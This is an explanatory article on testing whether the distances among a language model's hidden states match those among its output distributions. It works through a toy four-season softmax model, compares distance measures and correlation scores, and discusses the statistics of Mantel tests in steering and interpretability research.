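# Do hidden-state geometry and output-distribution geometry match in language models? Isometry tests and what they show

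## What would it mean for the two geometries to match?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities through a long calculation on lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, and so is the final list of probabilities. Researchers have found that the points for related ideas inside a model often form a recognisable shape. For instance, the days of the week lie in order around a loop. In 2026, several groups compared the shapes inside a model with the shapes among its outputs. The two can match under one definition of matching but not under another.

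### From a question to a list of probabilities

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, partly using information from the vectors at earlier positions.

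A hidden state, or activation, is a model's vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026, *From Associations to Activations*).

After the last layer, the hidden state at the end of the prompt has to become a set of probabilities. For this the model holds one more vector for every token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. The score of a token is the inner product of its unembedding vector with the hidden state: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. With $h$ for the final hidden state and $w_a$ for the unembedding vector of token $a$,

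$$p_a = \frac{e^{\,w_a\cdot h}}{\sum_b e^{\,w_b\cdot h}}.$$

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) starts from this form. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) adds a constant for each token and states explicitly that a hidden state from an earlier layer passes through all the remaining layers before the formula applies.

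The result is the output distribution, which much of this literature calls the model's "behaviour", though that word has a much broader meaning elsewhere. For the question about Monday, Wurgaft and colleagues expected most of the probability to fall on Friday and the rest on nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday. They compare this with how people who are wrong about what day it is mostly name the day before or after.

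The outputs form a loop only because the model gives small probabilities to days near the right one. If it put all its probability on the right answer every time, the output for Friday would be as far from the output for Thursday as from the output for Monday, and there would be no loop.

### Centroids and tables of distances

Many prompts share an answer. For example, two days after Monday and three days after Sunday are both Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues average the hidden states of all prompts with the same correct answer, and separately average their output distributions. Each average is a centroid, so the weekday task gives seven hidden-state centroids and seven output centroids. Each of these output centroids has eight entries, one for the probability of each day name and one for an "other" class that pools the remaining probability.

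The distances between the 21 pairs of days form one distance matrix for the hidden states and another for the outputs. We can compare these matrices entry by entry because both have the days as their rows and columns, whereas a hidden state has thousands of entries and an output has eight, with no correspondence between them.

An isometry is a mapping that keeps every distance. If $d_h(i,j)$ is the distance between the hidden-state centroids of answers $i$ and $j$, and $d_y(i,j)$ the distance between their output centroids, an isometry requires $d_y(i,j)=d_h(i,j)$ for every pair. A scaled isometry requires only

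$$d_y(i,j) = c\,d_h(i,j)$$

with the same positive constant $c$ throughout, as on a street plan where one centimetre stands for a hundred metres wherever one looks. Hidden states and probabilities have no common unit, so the scaled version is the sensible one to ask about.

### A model with four answers

For example, suppose a model answers questions about the four seasons, and its hidden states have only two entries. When the right answer is spring, the hidden state is $(1,0)$; for summer it is $(0,1)$, for autumn $(-1,0)$ and for winter $(0,-1)$. These four points are equally spaced around a circle, in the order of the year. Each season's unembedding vector is $k$ times its hidden state, with $k=2$, so spring's is $(2,0)$ and winter's is $(0,-2)$.

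The hidden state for spring has inner products with the four unembedding vectors of 2 for spring, 0 for summer, −2 for autumn and 0 for winter. Raising $e$ to these scores gives 7.389, 1, 0.135 and 1, which add up to 9.524. Dividing each by that total gives the first row of this table, and the other rows follow from the symmetry of the circle.

| Right answer | Hidden state | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
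|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 0) | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| Summer | (0, 1) | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
| Autumn | (−1, 0) | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.105 |
| Winter | (0, −1) | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.776 |

The toy model shows the pattern Wurgaft and colleagues expected for weekdays. Most of the probability goes to the right season, and the neighbouring seasons get more of the rest than the opposite season does. A larger $k$ puts more probability on the right season. At $k=5$, the right season would get 0.987 and its neighbours less than 0.007 each.

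In this model every prompt about spring produces the same hidden state, so the centroid is that state. Real prompts produce varying hidden states, and the average of their outputs generally differs slightly from the output that the hidden-state centroid would produce. For example, if half the spring prompts gave $(1.5,0)$ and half gave $(0.5,0)$, their hidden-state centroid would still be $(1,0)$, for which the formula gives spring a probability of 0.776. But the two kinds of prompt give spring probabilities of 0.907 and 0.534, which average 0.721. An isometry test compares hidden-state and output centroids that are computed separately.

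### Order, proportion and cause

In the weakest sense, the two geometries match if both spaces rank the pairs in the same order from nearest to farthest. This is the order claim. In the toy model, the hidden states of neighbouring seasons are $\sqrt2\approx1.414$ apart, and those of opposite seasons are 2 apart. These tests usually compare output distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It is 0.593 for neighbouring seasons and 0.762 for opposite seasons. The order claim holds here because opposite seasons are farther apart than neighbouring ones in both spaces.

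The rank order of all the distances nearly determines the arrangement of a large set of points, apart from its size and orientation, but leaves much of it open when there are only four points. Picozzi compares different models by correlating the ranks in their distance matrices, which tests whether two models put the same pairs of contexts in the same order from near to far.

The proportion claim is stronger because it requires a scaled isometry, which the toy model does not have. Opposite seasons are 1.41 times as far apart as neighbours among the hidden states, but only 1.28 times as far apart among the outputs, so no single constant converts the hidden-state distances into the output distances. The model's outputs depend only on the two numbers in its hidden state, which shows that distances need not be proportional even when the hidden state fully determines the output.

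Wurgaft and colleagues make an approximate version of the proportion claim for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They measure distance along curves fitted through the centroids. They report a weaker match for straight-line distances between hidden states, so the claim depends on which distance is used.

Both claims concern two tables of numbers. Neither implies the causal claim, that the distances among hidden states affect the output. A change to the toy model illustrates the difference. Suppose we give each hidden state four entries instead of two. The first two hold the corner as before, and the last two hold a copy of it ten times as large, so spring becomes $(1,0,10,0)$ and autumn $(-1,0,-10,0)$. If we also extend every unembedding vector with two zeros, the copy adds nothing to any score, and the outputs in the table above don't change.

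Neighbouring seasons are now about 14.2 apart and opposite seasons about 20.1. Every distance has grown by the same factor, so any test of order or proportion gives the same result as before. But the copy accounts for 99 per cent of each squared distance and has no effect on the output. Replacing the copy in the spring state with the copy from autumn moves the hidden state 20 units and leaves the output unchanged. Replacing the first two entries instead moves the hidden state only 2 units, but lowers the probability of spring from 0.776 to 0.014.

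Inspecting the distance matrices would not distinguish this model from one in which all four entries affect the output. A researcher can tell them apart by changing a hidden state and recording what happens to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues accept this limit for their own result, describing the agreement of distances as correlational and using interventions for evidence about cause.

The two geometries could also agree without the causal claim being true. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an account of the same work for general readers by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, traces both loops of weekdays to the training text, where "Monday" appears near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days. If this pattern shapes both the hidden states and the outputs, similar loops could appear in both even if the distances between hidden states have little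 to do with the distances between outputs. Goodfire stresses that the two geometries "need not align at all".

Park and colleagues argue that two hidden vectors should count as close when they produce similar outputs, and they see little reason to expect ordinary straight-line distance to have that property. Picozzi likewise uses a pullback metric, which measures a small change in a hidden state by the change it causes in the output. By that measure, the inert copy reasonably has zero length. But defining distance by effects on outputs builds in the match between the two geometries, so an isometry test is informative only if the distances between hidden states are computed from the hidden states alone.

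### Where the method comes from

Comparing tables of distances is much older than language models. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked how something in the mind can stand for something in the world. They argued that the relations among mental representations correspond to the relations among the things represented, and called this a second-order isomorphism. For example, whatever represents a square in someone's head need not be square, but it should be more closely related to whatever represents a rectangle than to whatever represents a flash of green light.

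Neuroscientists later needed the same idea for a practical reason. A brain scanner records activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue, a computational model of vision has its own units, and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which volume. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed computing a table for each system of how much its responses differ from one another, then comparing the tables instead of the activity patterns. They did this for images of objects, comparing scans of early visual cortex and of a region that responds to faces with a range of computational models. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*, used the approach to ask whether corresponding brain codes in humans and monkeys convey the same information.

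The comparison could also use behavioural data. The MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, lists several kinds, including people's explicit judgements of dissimilarity, their reaction times and how often they confuse one item with another. Confusion frequencies resemble a language model's output distribution. We could read each row of the seasons table as a record of one person's answers. In the spring row, the person is asked for spring and says "spring" 776 times in a thousand and "autumn" 14 times.

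Schiekiera and colleagues used the method to compare a language model's hidden states with its behaviour, which to their knowledge nobody had yet done directly. To measure behaviour, they had models choose or produce words associated with a given word, and built a table of similarities from the responses rather than from the next-token distribution.

Researchers can record every hidden state and output probability in a language model, and can rerun the calculation that leads from one to the other with any number changed. The neuroscientists of 2008 could not do this with a brain. This access makes the causal claim testable in a way it rarely is for a brain. It also makes a correlation alone less informative, because a hidden state close to the output has a short, direct route to it, so some agreement between the two tables would not be surprising.

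### What depends on the answer

Whether the two geometries match matters in practice for controlling a model through steering, which means replacing or shifting a hidden state during a run to change the output. The common method adds a fixed vector, which moves the state along a straight line. Park and colleagues describe such methods as often brittle and usually less effective than more direct retraining of the model. Wurgaft and colleagues cite earlier findings that steering makes text less fluent and has unstable side effects. They attribute these problems to the assumption that the space of hidden states is flat.

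If the match between the two geometries is real and causal, someone who wants to move a model from "Monday" towards "Friday" could use the arrangement of the hidden-state centroids to choose a route. They could also predict, before running the model, which days it would favour along the way. The distances between centroids would let them estimate roughly how much the output would change with a given step.

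We could also use a match to infer a model's hidden-state geometry from its outputs, which are all that many people who work with a language model can see. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest this use for their comparison, since it tests how much of a model's internal organisation can be recovered from its answers. A reliable correlation may be enough for that purpose. Steering needs the causal claim, because a path through the inert copy in the four-season model would look just as orderly, but following it would not change any answers.

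## How are the distances measured?

The formula for distance partly determines whether the toy model's two geometries match. With Hellinger distance, the output distributions for opposite seasons are 1.28 times as far apart as those for neighbouring seasons. The same ratio for the hidden states is 1.41. Other standard formulas give 1.31 or 2 for the same four output distributions.

### Distances between output distributions

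Most of these formulas start from the overlap between two distributions, known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For each outcome, multiply its two probabilities and take the square root, then add up the results:

$$C(p,q)=\sum_a\sqrt{p_a\,q_a}.$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcome in common. For spring and summer the four terms are 0.285, 0.285, 0.039 and 0.039, so $C=0.648$. For spring and autumn $C=0.420$.

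The Hellinger distance is $H=\sqrt{1-C}$. It is also a straight-line distance. If we replace every probability by its square root, the squares of the new entries add up to 1, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. Spring becomes (0.881, 0.324, 0.119, 0.324). The Hellinger distance is then

$$H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p-\sqrt q\rVert,$$

where the factor $1/\sqrt2$ sets the maximum to 1. Wurgaft and colleagues work with the square roots because ordinary curve-fitting tools then apply to distributions. Taking square roots also gives small probabilities more weight. A rise from 0.014 to 0.105 moves the entry by 0.205, while a rise of the same size from 0.685 to 0.776 moves it by only 0.053. This suits the weekday task, whose loop depends on small probabilities.

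A straight line between two points on the sphere passes through its interior, where the squared entries no longer add up to 1. The Fisher–Rao distance follows the surface instead, along a great circle:

$$d_{FR}(p,q)=2\arccos C(p,q).$$

The factor of 2 in the Fisher-Rao distance is a convention. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) obtains it by mapping each probability to twice its square root, which puts the distributions on a sphere of radius 2. With this convention, the largest possible distance is $\pi$. Picozzi uses this distance for next-token distributions.

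The Bhattacharyya distance is $D_B=-\ln C$, which has no upper limit. All three distances grow as the overlap shrinks, so they rank any set of pairs in the same order. Choosing among them therefore can't affect the order claim, but it does affect the proportion claim. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026) gives the formulas for converting between Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distance.

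The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is different, because it isn't a function of the overlap:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by $p$. Its value generally depends on the direction. For example, the two kinds of spring prompt from earlier have hidden states $(1.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$, and the divergence is 0.340 from the first output to the second and 0.546 from the second to the first. Researchers often add the two directions to get a symmetrised KL divergence. Between the four seasons, both directions give the same value because the model is symmetric.

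| Distance in the toy model | Neighbours | Opposites | Ratio | True metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between hidden states | 1.414 | 2 | 1.41 | yes |
| Hellinger | 0.593 | 0.762 | 1.28 | yes |
| Fisher–Rao | 1.732 | 2.275 | 1.31 | yes |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.434 | 0.868 | 2 | no |
| KL | 1.523 | 3.046 | 2 | no |
| Square root of KL | 1.234 | 1.745 | 1.41 | no |

A true metric is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality: a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. KL fails the last condition. If we go from spring to autumn through an output that gives each season a probability of 0.25, the two legs are 0.66 and 0.87, which add up to 1.52, half the direct 3.05. Bhattacharyya distance also fails, with 0.39 for the detour and 0.87 for the direct route. Hellinger distance satisfies the inequality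 in this example, with 0.84 for the detour and 0.76 for the direct route. The square root of KL fails narrowly, with 1.741 for the detour and 1.745 for the direct route.

This failure matters to anyone drawing the distances as a map. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) plots the outputs of Llama 2 models as trajectories using Hellinger distance, and compares this distance with the Bhattacharyya distance and symmetrised KL. One coordinate in that comparison was imaginary, so no arrangement of points in Euclidean space could reproduce all the distances.

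Still, the square root of KL is the only output measure in the table that is proportional to the straight-line distance between hidden states. It is 0.873 times that distance for every pair, so by this measure the toy model does have a scaled isometry. A formula from Teoh, Quinn and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding*, explains why. Applied to softmax outputs, it reads

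$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)=(h-h')\cdot(\bar w-\bar w'),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that $h$ produces. For spring, $\bar w$ is $(1.523,0)$, which is 1.523 times the hidden state, and the same factor holds for the other seasons. The symmetrised divergence is therefore 1.523 times the squared distance between hidden states.

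The constant factor comes from the symmetry of the four points. If we double spring's hidden state to $(2,0)$, its $\bar w$ becomes $(1.928,0)$, which is only 0.964 times the state, so the factor is no longer the same for all four points. We have no reason to expect the hidden states of a real model to be this symmetric.

### Saturation

Raising the multiplier $k$ makes the toy model more confident but leaves the hidden states, and all the distances between them, as they were.

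| $k$ | Probability of the right season | Hellinger, neighbours | Hellinger, opposites | KL, neighbours | KL, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.175 | 0.245 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.593 | 0.762 | 1.52 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.915 | 0.987 | 4.93 | 9.87 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.993 | 0.9999 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

At $k=0.5$ the Hellinger ratio is 1.40, close to the 1.41 of the hidden states. At $k=10$ it is 1.007, because the outputs barely overlap and every pair is just below the maximum distance of 1. The pairs keep the same order, but their distances differ by only 0.007, so a little noise in the output centroids could reverse that order.

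Physicists met the same problem when they tried to map the predictions of statistical models. Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, found that distances of the Hellinger type become nearly equal as the number of possible outcomes grows, because almost every pair of distributions loses its overlap. Repeated sampling has a similar effect. If we draw $N$ independent answers from each distribution, the overlap becomes $C^N$, and with ten draws it falls from 0.648 to 0.013 for neighbouring seasons. To remove the effect, they divided the squared distance by the number of draws and let that number go to zero. Up to a constant factor, this gives

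$$\lim_{N\to0}\frac{1-C^N}{N}=-\ln C,$$

which is the Bhattacharyya distance. It keeps growing as the overlap vanishes, but at the cost of the triangle inequality.

For language models, a weak match by Hellinger distance could therefore just reflect confident answers. In the task about ages, for example, the output distribution for 20 might barely overlap with those for 60 and 90. Both pairs would then have a Hellinger distance of about 1, although 90 is much further from 20 than 60 is.

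### Distances between hidden states

Straight-line, or Euclidean, distance is the obvious choice for hidden states. The main alternative is cosine distance, which depends only on the directions of the vectors. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, where the cosine is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. In the toy model, cosine distance is 1 for neighbours and 2 for opposites, and the angles are 90 and 180 degrees. Opposites are therefore twice as far apart as neighbours by either measure, but only 1.41 times as far apart by Euclidean distance.

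Angles depend on where the origin lies. If every hidden state had a third entry of 10, the Euclidean distances would stay the same, but the angles would shrink to 8.1 and 11.4 degrees, with a ratio of 1.42. A component shared by all the hidden states can therefore change the result of a proportion test that uses angles.

The length of a hidden state also affects the output, but cosine distance ignores it. The states $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ have a cosine distance of zero, yet the first gives spring a probability of 0.776 and the second 0.964, and the Hellinger distance between their outputs is 0.216. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, describe length at the final layer as an inverse temperature, meaning that direction determines the order of the scores and length determines how sharply the probability concentrates. Their description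 leaves out the constants for each token. They also note that modern models repeatedly rescale their hidden states, which limits the influence of length.

Haim and McNamee tested both distances on passages from Wikipedia, in three models of seven to eight billion parameters. For each layer they correlated the distances between hidden states with the symmetrised KL divergence between outputs. Every passage ended in a full stop. At that last token, both Euclidean and angular distance agreed better with the outputs as depth increased. They then repeated the test on the fourth token from the end, which varies from passage to passage. Here angular distance became positively correlated with the outputs in the later layers, while Euclidean distance went from a negative correlation to roughly none. Haim and McNamee attribute the difference to vector lengths, which affect Euclidean distance through

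$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert\cos\theta$$

but had little to do with how similar the outputs were.

Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday prompts all end in "A:", so their hidden states resemble those in the full-stop case, where Euclidean distance did well. Euclidean distance would be riskier for hidden states from different words. Picozzi, who compares varied contexts, uses cosine distance.

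Wurgaft and colleagues also use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each hidden state from 4,096 entries to 64 before measuring distances. PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first 64 directions can shorten Euclidean distances but never lengthen them.

Keeping 64 PCA directions discards no variation in two of the four tasks. The weekday task has 49 prompts and the letter task has 48, and 49 points vary in at most 48 independent directions. The month task has 84 prompts and the age task has 909, so PCA can discard some variation there. PCA keeps the directions along which the hidden states vary most, which may not be the ones that most affect the output, so it could discard a direction with little variation but a large effect on the output.

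### Distance along a curve

For the hidden states, Wurgaft and colleagues fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, that passes exactly through every centroid. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop, and they place each centroid along it by its angle in the first two principal components. For letters and ages, they supply the known order. To measure the distance between two centroids, they divide the curve between them into 150 steps and add up the straight-line lengths of the steps.

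The procedure for outputs is similar, but the curve has to stay on the sphere of square roots. Wurgaft and colleagues fit the curve in a flat space that touches the sphere near the middle of the centroids, then project it back onto the sphere. They add up the Hellinger distances between successive points on the curve.

The sum has no upper limit. Teoh and colleagues illustrate this with bell curves of equal width $\sigma$. The great-circle distance between any two is at most $\pi$, however far apart their means are. But if one curve slides from mean $\mu_P$ to mean $\mu_Q$ at constant width, its path has length $|\mu_P-\mu_Q|/\sigma$, which grows without limit as the means move apart. Similarly, a path from 20 to 90 through the outputs for all the ages in between is longer than one from 20 to 60, even if the outputs at the two ends don't overlap in either case.

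If the hidden-state curve in the toy model is the circle itself, neighbouring seasons are 1.571 apart along it and opposite seasons are 3.142 apart. If great-circle arcs join the outputs of neighbouring seasons, the small Hellinger steps along those arcs add up to 0.612 between neighbours and 1.224 between opposites. The ratio of the opposite distance to the neighbouring distance is 2 in both spaces, so the match is exact.

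The match would be exact for any $k$. At $k=10$ the along-curve lengths in output space are 1.101 and 2.202, again with a ratio of 2, although the straight-line distances there are almost equal. The points are evenly spaced around a loop in both spaces, so two steps are always twice as long as one. This makes along-curve distance resistant to saturation, but for evenly spaced answers, a perfect match follows from the order and the spacing alone.

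### Choices made before any distance

A language model's vocabulary contains several tokens for the same answer, such as "Monday" with and without a leading space, or "monday". Wurgaft and colleagues compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary, then add up the probabilities of all the spellings of each answer. Suppose one prompt puts 0.776 on "Spring" and another puts 0.776 on "spring", with the remaining probabilities identical. The Hellinger distance between the two outputs is 0.881 before the spellings are combined and 0 afterwards.

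Pooling can never push outputs further apart, because

$$\sqrt{p_1q_1}+\sqrt{p_2q_2}\le\sqrt{(p_1+p_2)(q_1+q_2)},$$

so the overlap can only rise. *An Information Geometric Framework for Dimensionality Reduction* (2008) proves the corresponding result for continuous variables, where discarding some of the variables never increases the Hellinger distance. Picozzi confirmed the effect on language models by reducing each next-token distribution to the probabilities of the first byte of the following text. The divergence shrank for every pair.

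The "other" class also pools words, so differences within it disappear, but differences in its total probability still count toward the distance between answers. If half the probability for spring prompts went to words that aren't seasons, and none did for summer prompts, the Hellinger distance between spring and summer would rise from 0.593 to 0.736, nearly that of opposite seasons, even though the relative probabilities of the four seasons had not changed. Restricting the distribution to the four seasons and rescaling it to add up to 1 would remove this effect, but would also hide a model's failure to name a season. Haim and McNamee used only the scores of the twelve month names in their task about months.

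Researchers must also choose where to take the hidden state. Wurgaft and colleagues use the last token of the prompt at layer 28, which they argue is late enough for the model to have finished computing the geometry. The choices of token and layer depend on each other. When Haim and McNamee shifted hidden states in the months task, changes at the last token mattered mainly in the final third of the layers. In earlier layers, changes at the words for the starting month and the interval had more effect. A hidden state from the last token at an early layer would therefore probably hold little information about the answer.

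### Two outputs for one centroid

As the two kinds of spring prompt showed, the average of an answer's outputs differs from the output of its average hidden state. Either could serve as the answer's "output centroid". If $n$ prompts $x$ share the answer $a$ and $\bar h_a$ is the average of their hidden states, the two are

$$\bar p_a=\frac1n\sum_{x}p(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad q_a=p_{h\leftarrow\bar h_a},$$

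where the arrow stands for replacing the hidden state. Only $q_a$ is what the hidden-state centroid itself induces. The isometry test of Wurgaft and colleagues uses $\bar p_a$.

At the final layer, averaging hidden states averages the scores, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. Averaging outputs takes the ordinary mean of the probabilities. Park and colleagues compare the first to an AND and the second to an OR. They tested two contexts, one leading to "Paris" and the other to "Berlin". At the midpoint between the hidden vectors, continuations plausible in both contexts, such as "the" and "called", gained probability, while the two city names lost it. Averaging the two outputs instead keeps probability on both cities.

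Centroids average prompts with the same right answer, so the two versions differ less than that when the model answers correctly. But Llama 3.1 8B got 14 per cent of the prompts wrong in Haim and McNamee's version of the weekday task. Wurgaft and colleagues group prompts by the right answer even when the model gets it wrong, while Haim and McNamee group them by the model's own answer.

Suppose six of seven spring prompts produce the spring state $(1,0)$ and one produces the autumn state $(-1,0)$. The average output gives spring 0.667, autumn 0.123 and the other two seasons 0.105 each, so the mistake shows up as extra probability on autumn. The average hidden state is $(0.714,0)$, and inserting it gives spring 0.651, autumn 0.037 and the other two 0.156 each. The Hellinger distance between these two outputs for the same centroid is 0.132, and autumn is more likely than summer only in the first.

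In a full model, $q_a$ also depends on the prompt that receives the centroid, because the layers after the insertion still attend to the earlier tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore average their steering results over 16 prompts. When they steer along the fitted curve, they replace only the 64 principal components of each prompt's hidden state and leave the rest unchanged. A close match between the distances among $\bar h_a$ and those among $\bar p_a$ does not determine how far apart the outputs $q_a$ would be.

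## How are two sets of distances compared?

A distance matrix lists the distance between any two answers twice, because spring is as far from summer as summer is from spring. The comparison therefore uses only the upper triangle, which holds the $N(N-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal for $N$ answers. Four seasons give six entries, seven weekdays give 21 and twelve months give 66. Each pair of answers has two distances, one from each matrix, which we can plot as one dot.

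The diagonal must be left out because it holds each answer's distance to itself, which is zero in both matrices. For example, suppose the toy model's outputs formed a loop in the wrong order: spring, autumn, summer, winter. The correlation over the six pairs would be −0.5, but adding the four diagonal zeros would raise it to 0.92. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) warns brain-imaging researchers about the diagonal. In their matrices, it should reflect how reliably each condition's pattern repeats, but researchers typically do not estimate this.

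### A perfect correlation without proportion

The usual score is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_h-\bar d_h)(d_y-\bar d_y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_h-\bar d_h)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(d_y-\bar d_y)^2}},$$

where $d_h$ and $d_y$ are the two distances for the pair $i,j$ and the bars mark averages over all pairs. It equals 1 whenever the dots lie exactly on a rising straight line, $d_y=a+c\,d_h$. A scaled isometry also requires $a=0$, and $r$ is blind to $a$.

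In the toy model at $k=2$, four of the six dots lie at (1.414, 0.593) and the other two at (2, 0.762). A straight line passes through any two places, so $r=1$. At $k=10$ the two places are (1.414, 0.993) and (2, 0.9999), and $r$ is again exactly 1. The lines are very different, though:

$$d_y=0.187+0.287\,d_h\quad(k=2),\qquad d_y=0.977+0.011\,d_h\quad(k=10).$$

At $k=10$ nearly all of the output distance is the constant, and the hidden-state distance hardly matters.

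The toy model is an extreme case because it has only two different distances, but the correlation can also be high when the distances are more varied and not proportional. Suppose five answers lie at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 along a line in one space and at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in the other. The correlation between the two sets of ten pairwise distances is 0.915, yet the first two answers are 3 times as far apart in the second space as in the first, and the last two are 9 times as far apart.

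Spearman's correlation replaces each distance by its rank before applying the same formula, so it tests only the order claim. It is also 1 in the toy model at both values of $k$. According to *The topology of representational geometry*, Spearman's correlation is the common choice in brain imaging. Schiekiera and colleagues use Pearson's correlation for language models. Wurgaft and colleagues aim to test whether the distances are proportional, but they also score the match by correlation, which can't show whether they are.

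### Stricter scores

One remedy is to force the line through the origin. The best constant is then

$$c=\frac{\sum d_h d_y}{\sum d_h^2},$$

and we can report the error that remains, $\sqrt{\sum(d_y-c\,d_h)^2/\sum d_y^2}$. This error is zero only for a scaled isometry.

We can also divide $d_y$ by $d_h$ for each pair, then divide the largest ratio by the smallest. The result is 1 for a scaled isometry. This score depends only on the pairs with the largest and smallest ratios, so it is sensitive to noise but useful for finding where the two sets of distances don't match.

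Procrustes error compares the points themselves instead of the distances between them. We shift, rotate, reflect and resize one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then report the remaining squared distance as a share of the total squared spread. For the toy model, one set contains the hidden states and the other contains the square roots of the output distributions. We add two zeros to each hidden state so that the points in both sets have four entries.

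| Score | $k=2$ | $k=10$ | Scaled isometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant $a$ in the fitted line | 0.187 | 0.977 | 0 |
| Error of the fit through the origin | 4.8% | 16.6% | 0 |
| Largest ratio divided by smallest | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Procrustes error | 0.096 | 0.327 | 0 |

All the scores except the correlations get worse as the model becomes more confident. Anyone who has computed $r$ can compute most of the other scores from the same two tables.

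In real data $r$ would also fall as outputs saturate, because the remaining differences between output distances would be small compared with the noise. Random errors of about 0.01 in those distances would lower $r$ to roughly 0.3 at $k=10$ but leave it above 0.99 at $k=2$. A high $r$ therefore mostly shows that the distances vary much more than the noise does, and a low $r$ may only mean that the noise is large relative to that variation.

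### How many observations are there?

The 21 distances between weekdays come from only seven centroids. If an unusual prompt shifts Monday's centroid, six of the 21 distances change. The distances also constrain one another. Seven points in a plane have 14 coordinates, but shifting or rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the distances. This removes three degrees of freedom, so 11 numbers determine all 21 distances.

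The number of independent observations affects how large a correlation must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At the usual 5 per cent level, a correlation is significant above 0.43 with 21 independent observations, but it has to exceed 0.75 with seven. Neither threshold is right for a distance matrix, but using 0.43 would greatly overstate the evidence.

The more points there are, the more the pairs outnumber them. Schiekiera and colleagues estimate their correlations from 500,000 pairs of words drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000, so each word appears in about 200 pairs. Half a million pairs give a very precise estimate for those 5,000 words, but how well it holds for other words depends on which words are in the vocabulary and how many there are.

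*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which presents a software toolbox for neuroscience, treats the conditions as a random sample, so that conclusions extend to the population those conditions represent. This makes sense for nouns but less so for weekdays, since all seven are already in the test and there is no larger population to generalise to.

### The Mantel test

The standard way to get a p-value from two distance matrices is a permutation test that Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. The researcher multiplies the two distances for each pair of points and adds up the products. The researcher then shuffles the points in one matrix, rather than the individual distances, by moving each row together with its column, and computes the sum again. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose sum is at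 least as large as the original. Using $r$ instead of the sum gives the same p-value, because shuffling doesn't change the average or spread of the distances in either matrix.

Four seasons can be shuffled in 24 ways. Eight of these only rotate or flip the loop, which leaves every distance unchanged, so the p-value cannot be less than 8/24, or one third. The toy model's perfect correlation is therefore not significant. Seven evenly spaced weekdays can be shuffled in 5,040 ways, of which 14 leave every distance unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.003.

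The Mantel test accounts for the number of points, but it can give too many false positives when the points have a natural order. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of independent quantities across a map, each varying smoothly from place to place, as temperature does. A test at the 5 per cent level should give a false positive in 5 per cent of such cases. With the strongest smoothness they tried, the Mantel tests gave false positives in 25 to 40 per cent of cases with 50 sites, rising to as much as 55 per cent with 200 sites.

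The shuffling causes this problem. Nearby sites have similar values of both quantities, so small distances in one matrix tend to coincide with small distances in the other, even though the quantities are unrelated. Shuffling removes any link between the quantities, but it also destroys the spatial smoothness of one of them. The shuffled correlations therefore vary much less than correlations between two smooth, unrelated quantities, which makes an ordinary chance correlation look unusually strong.

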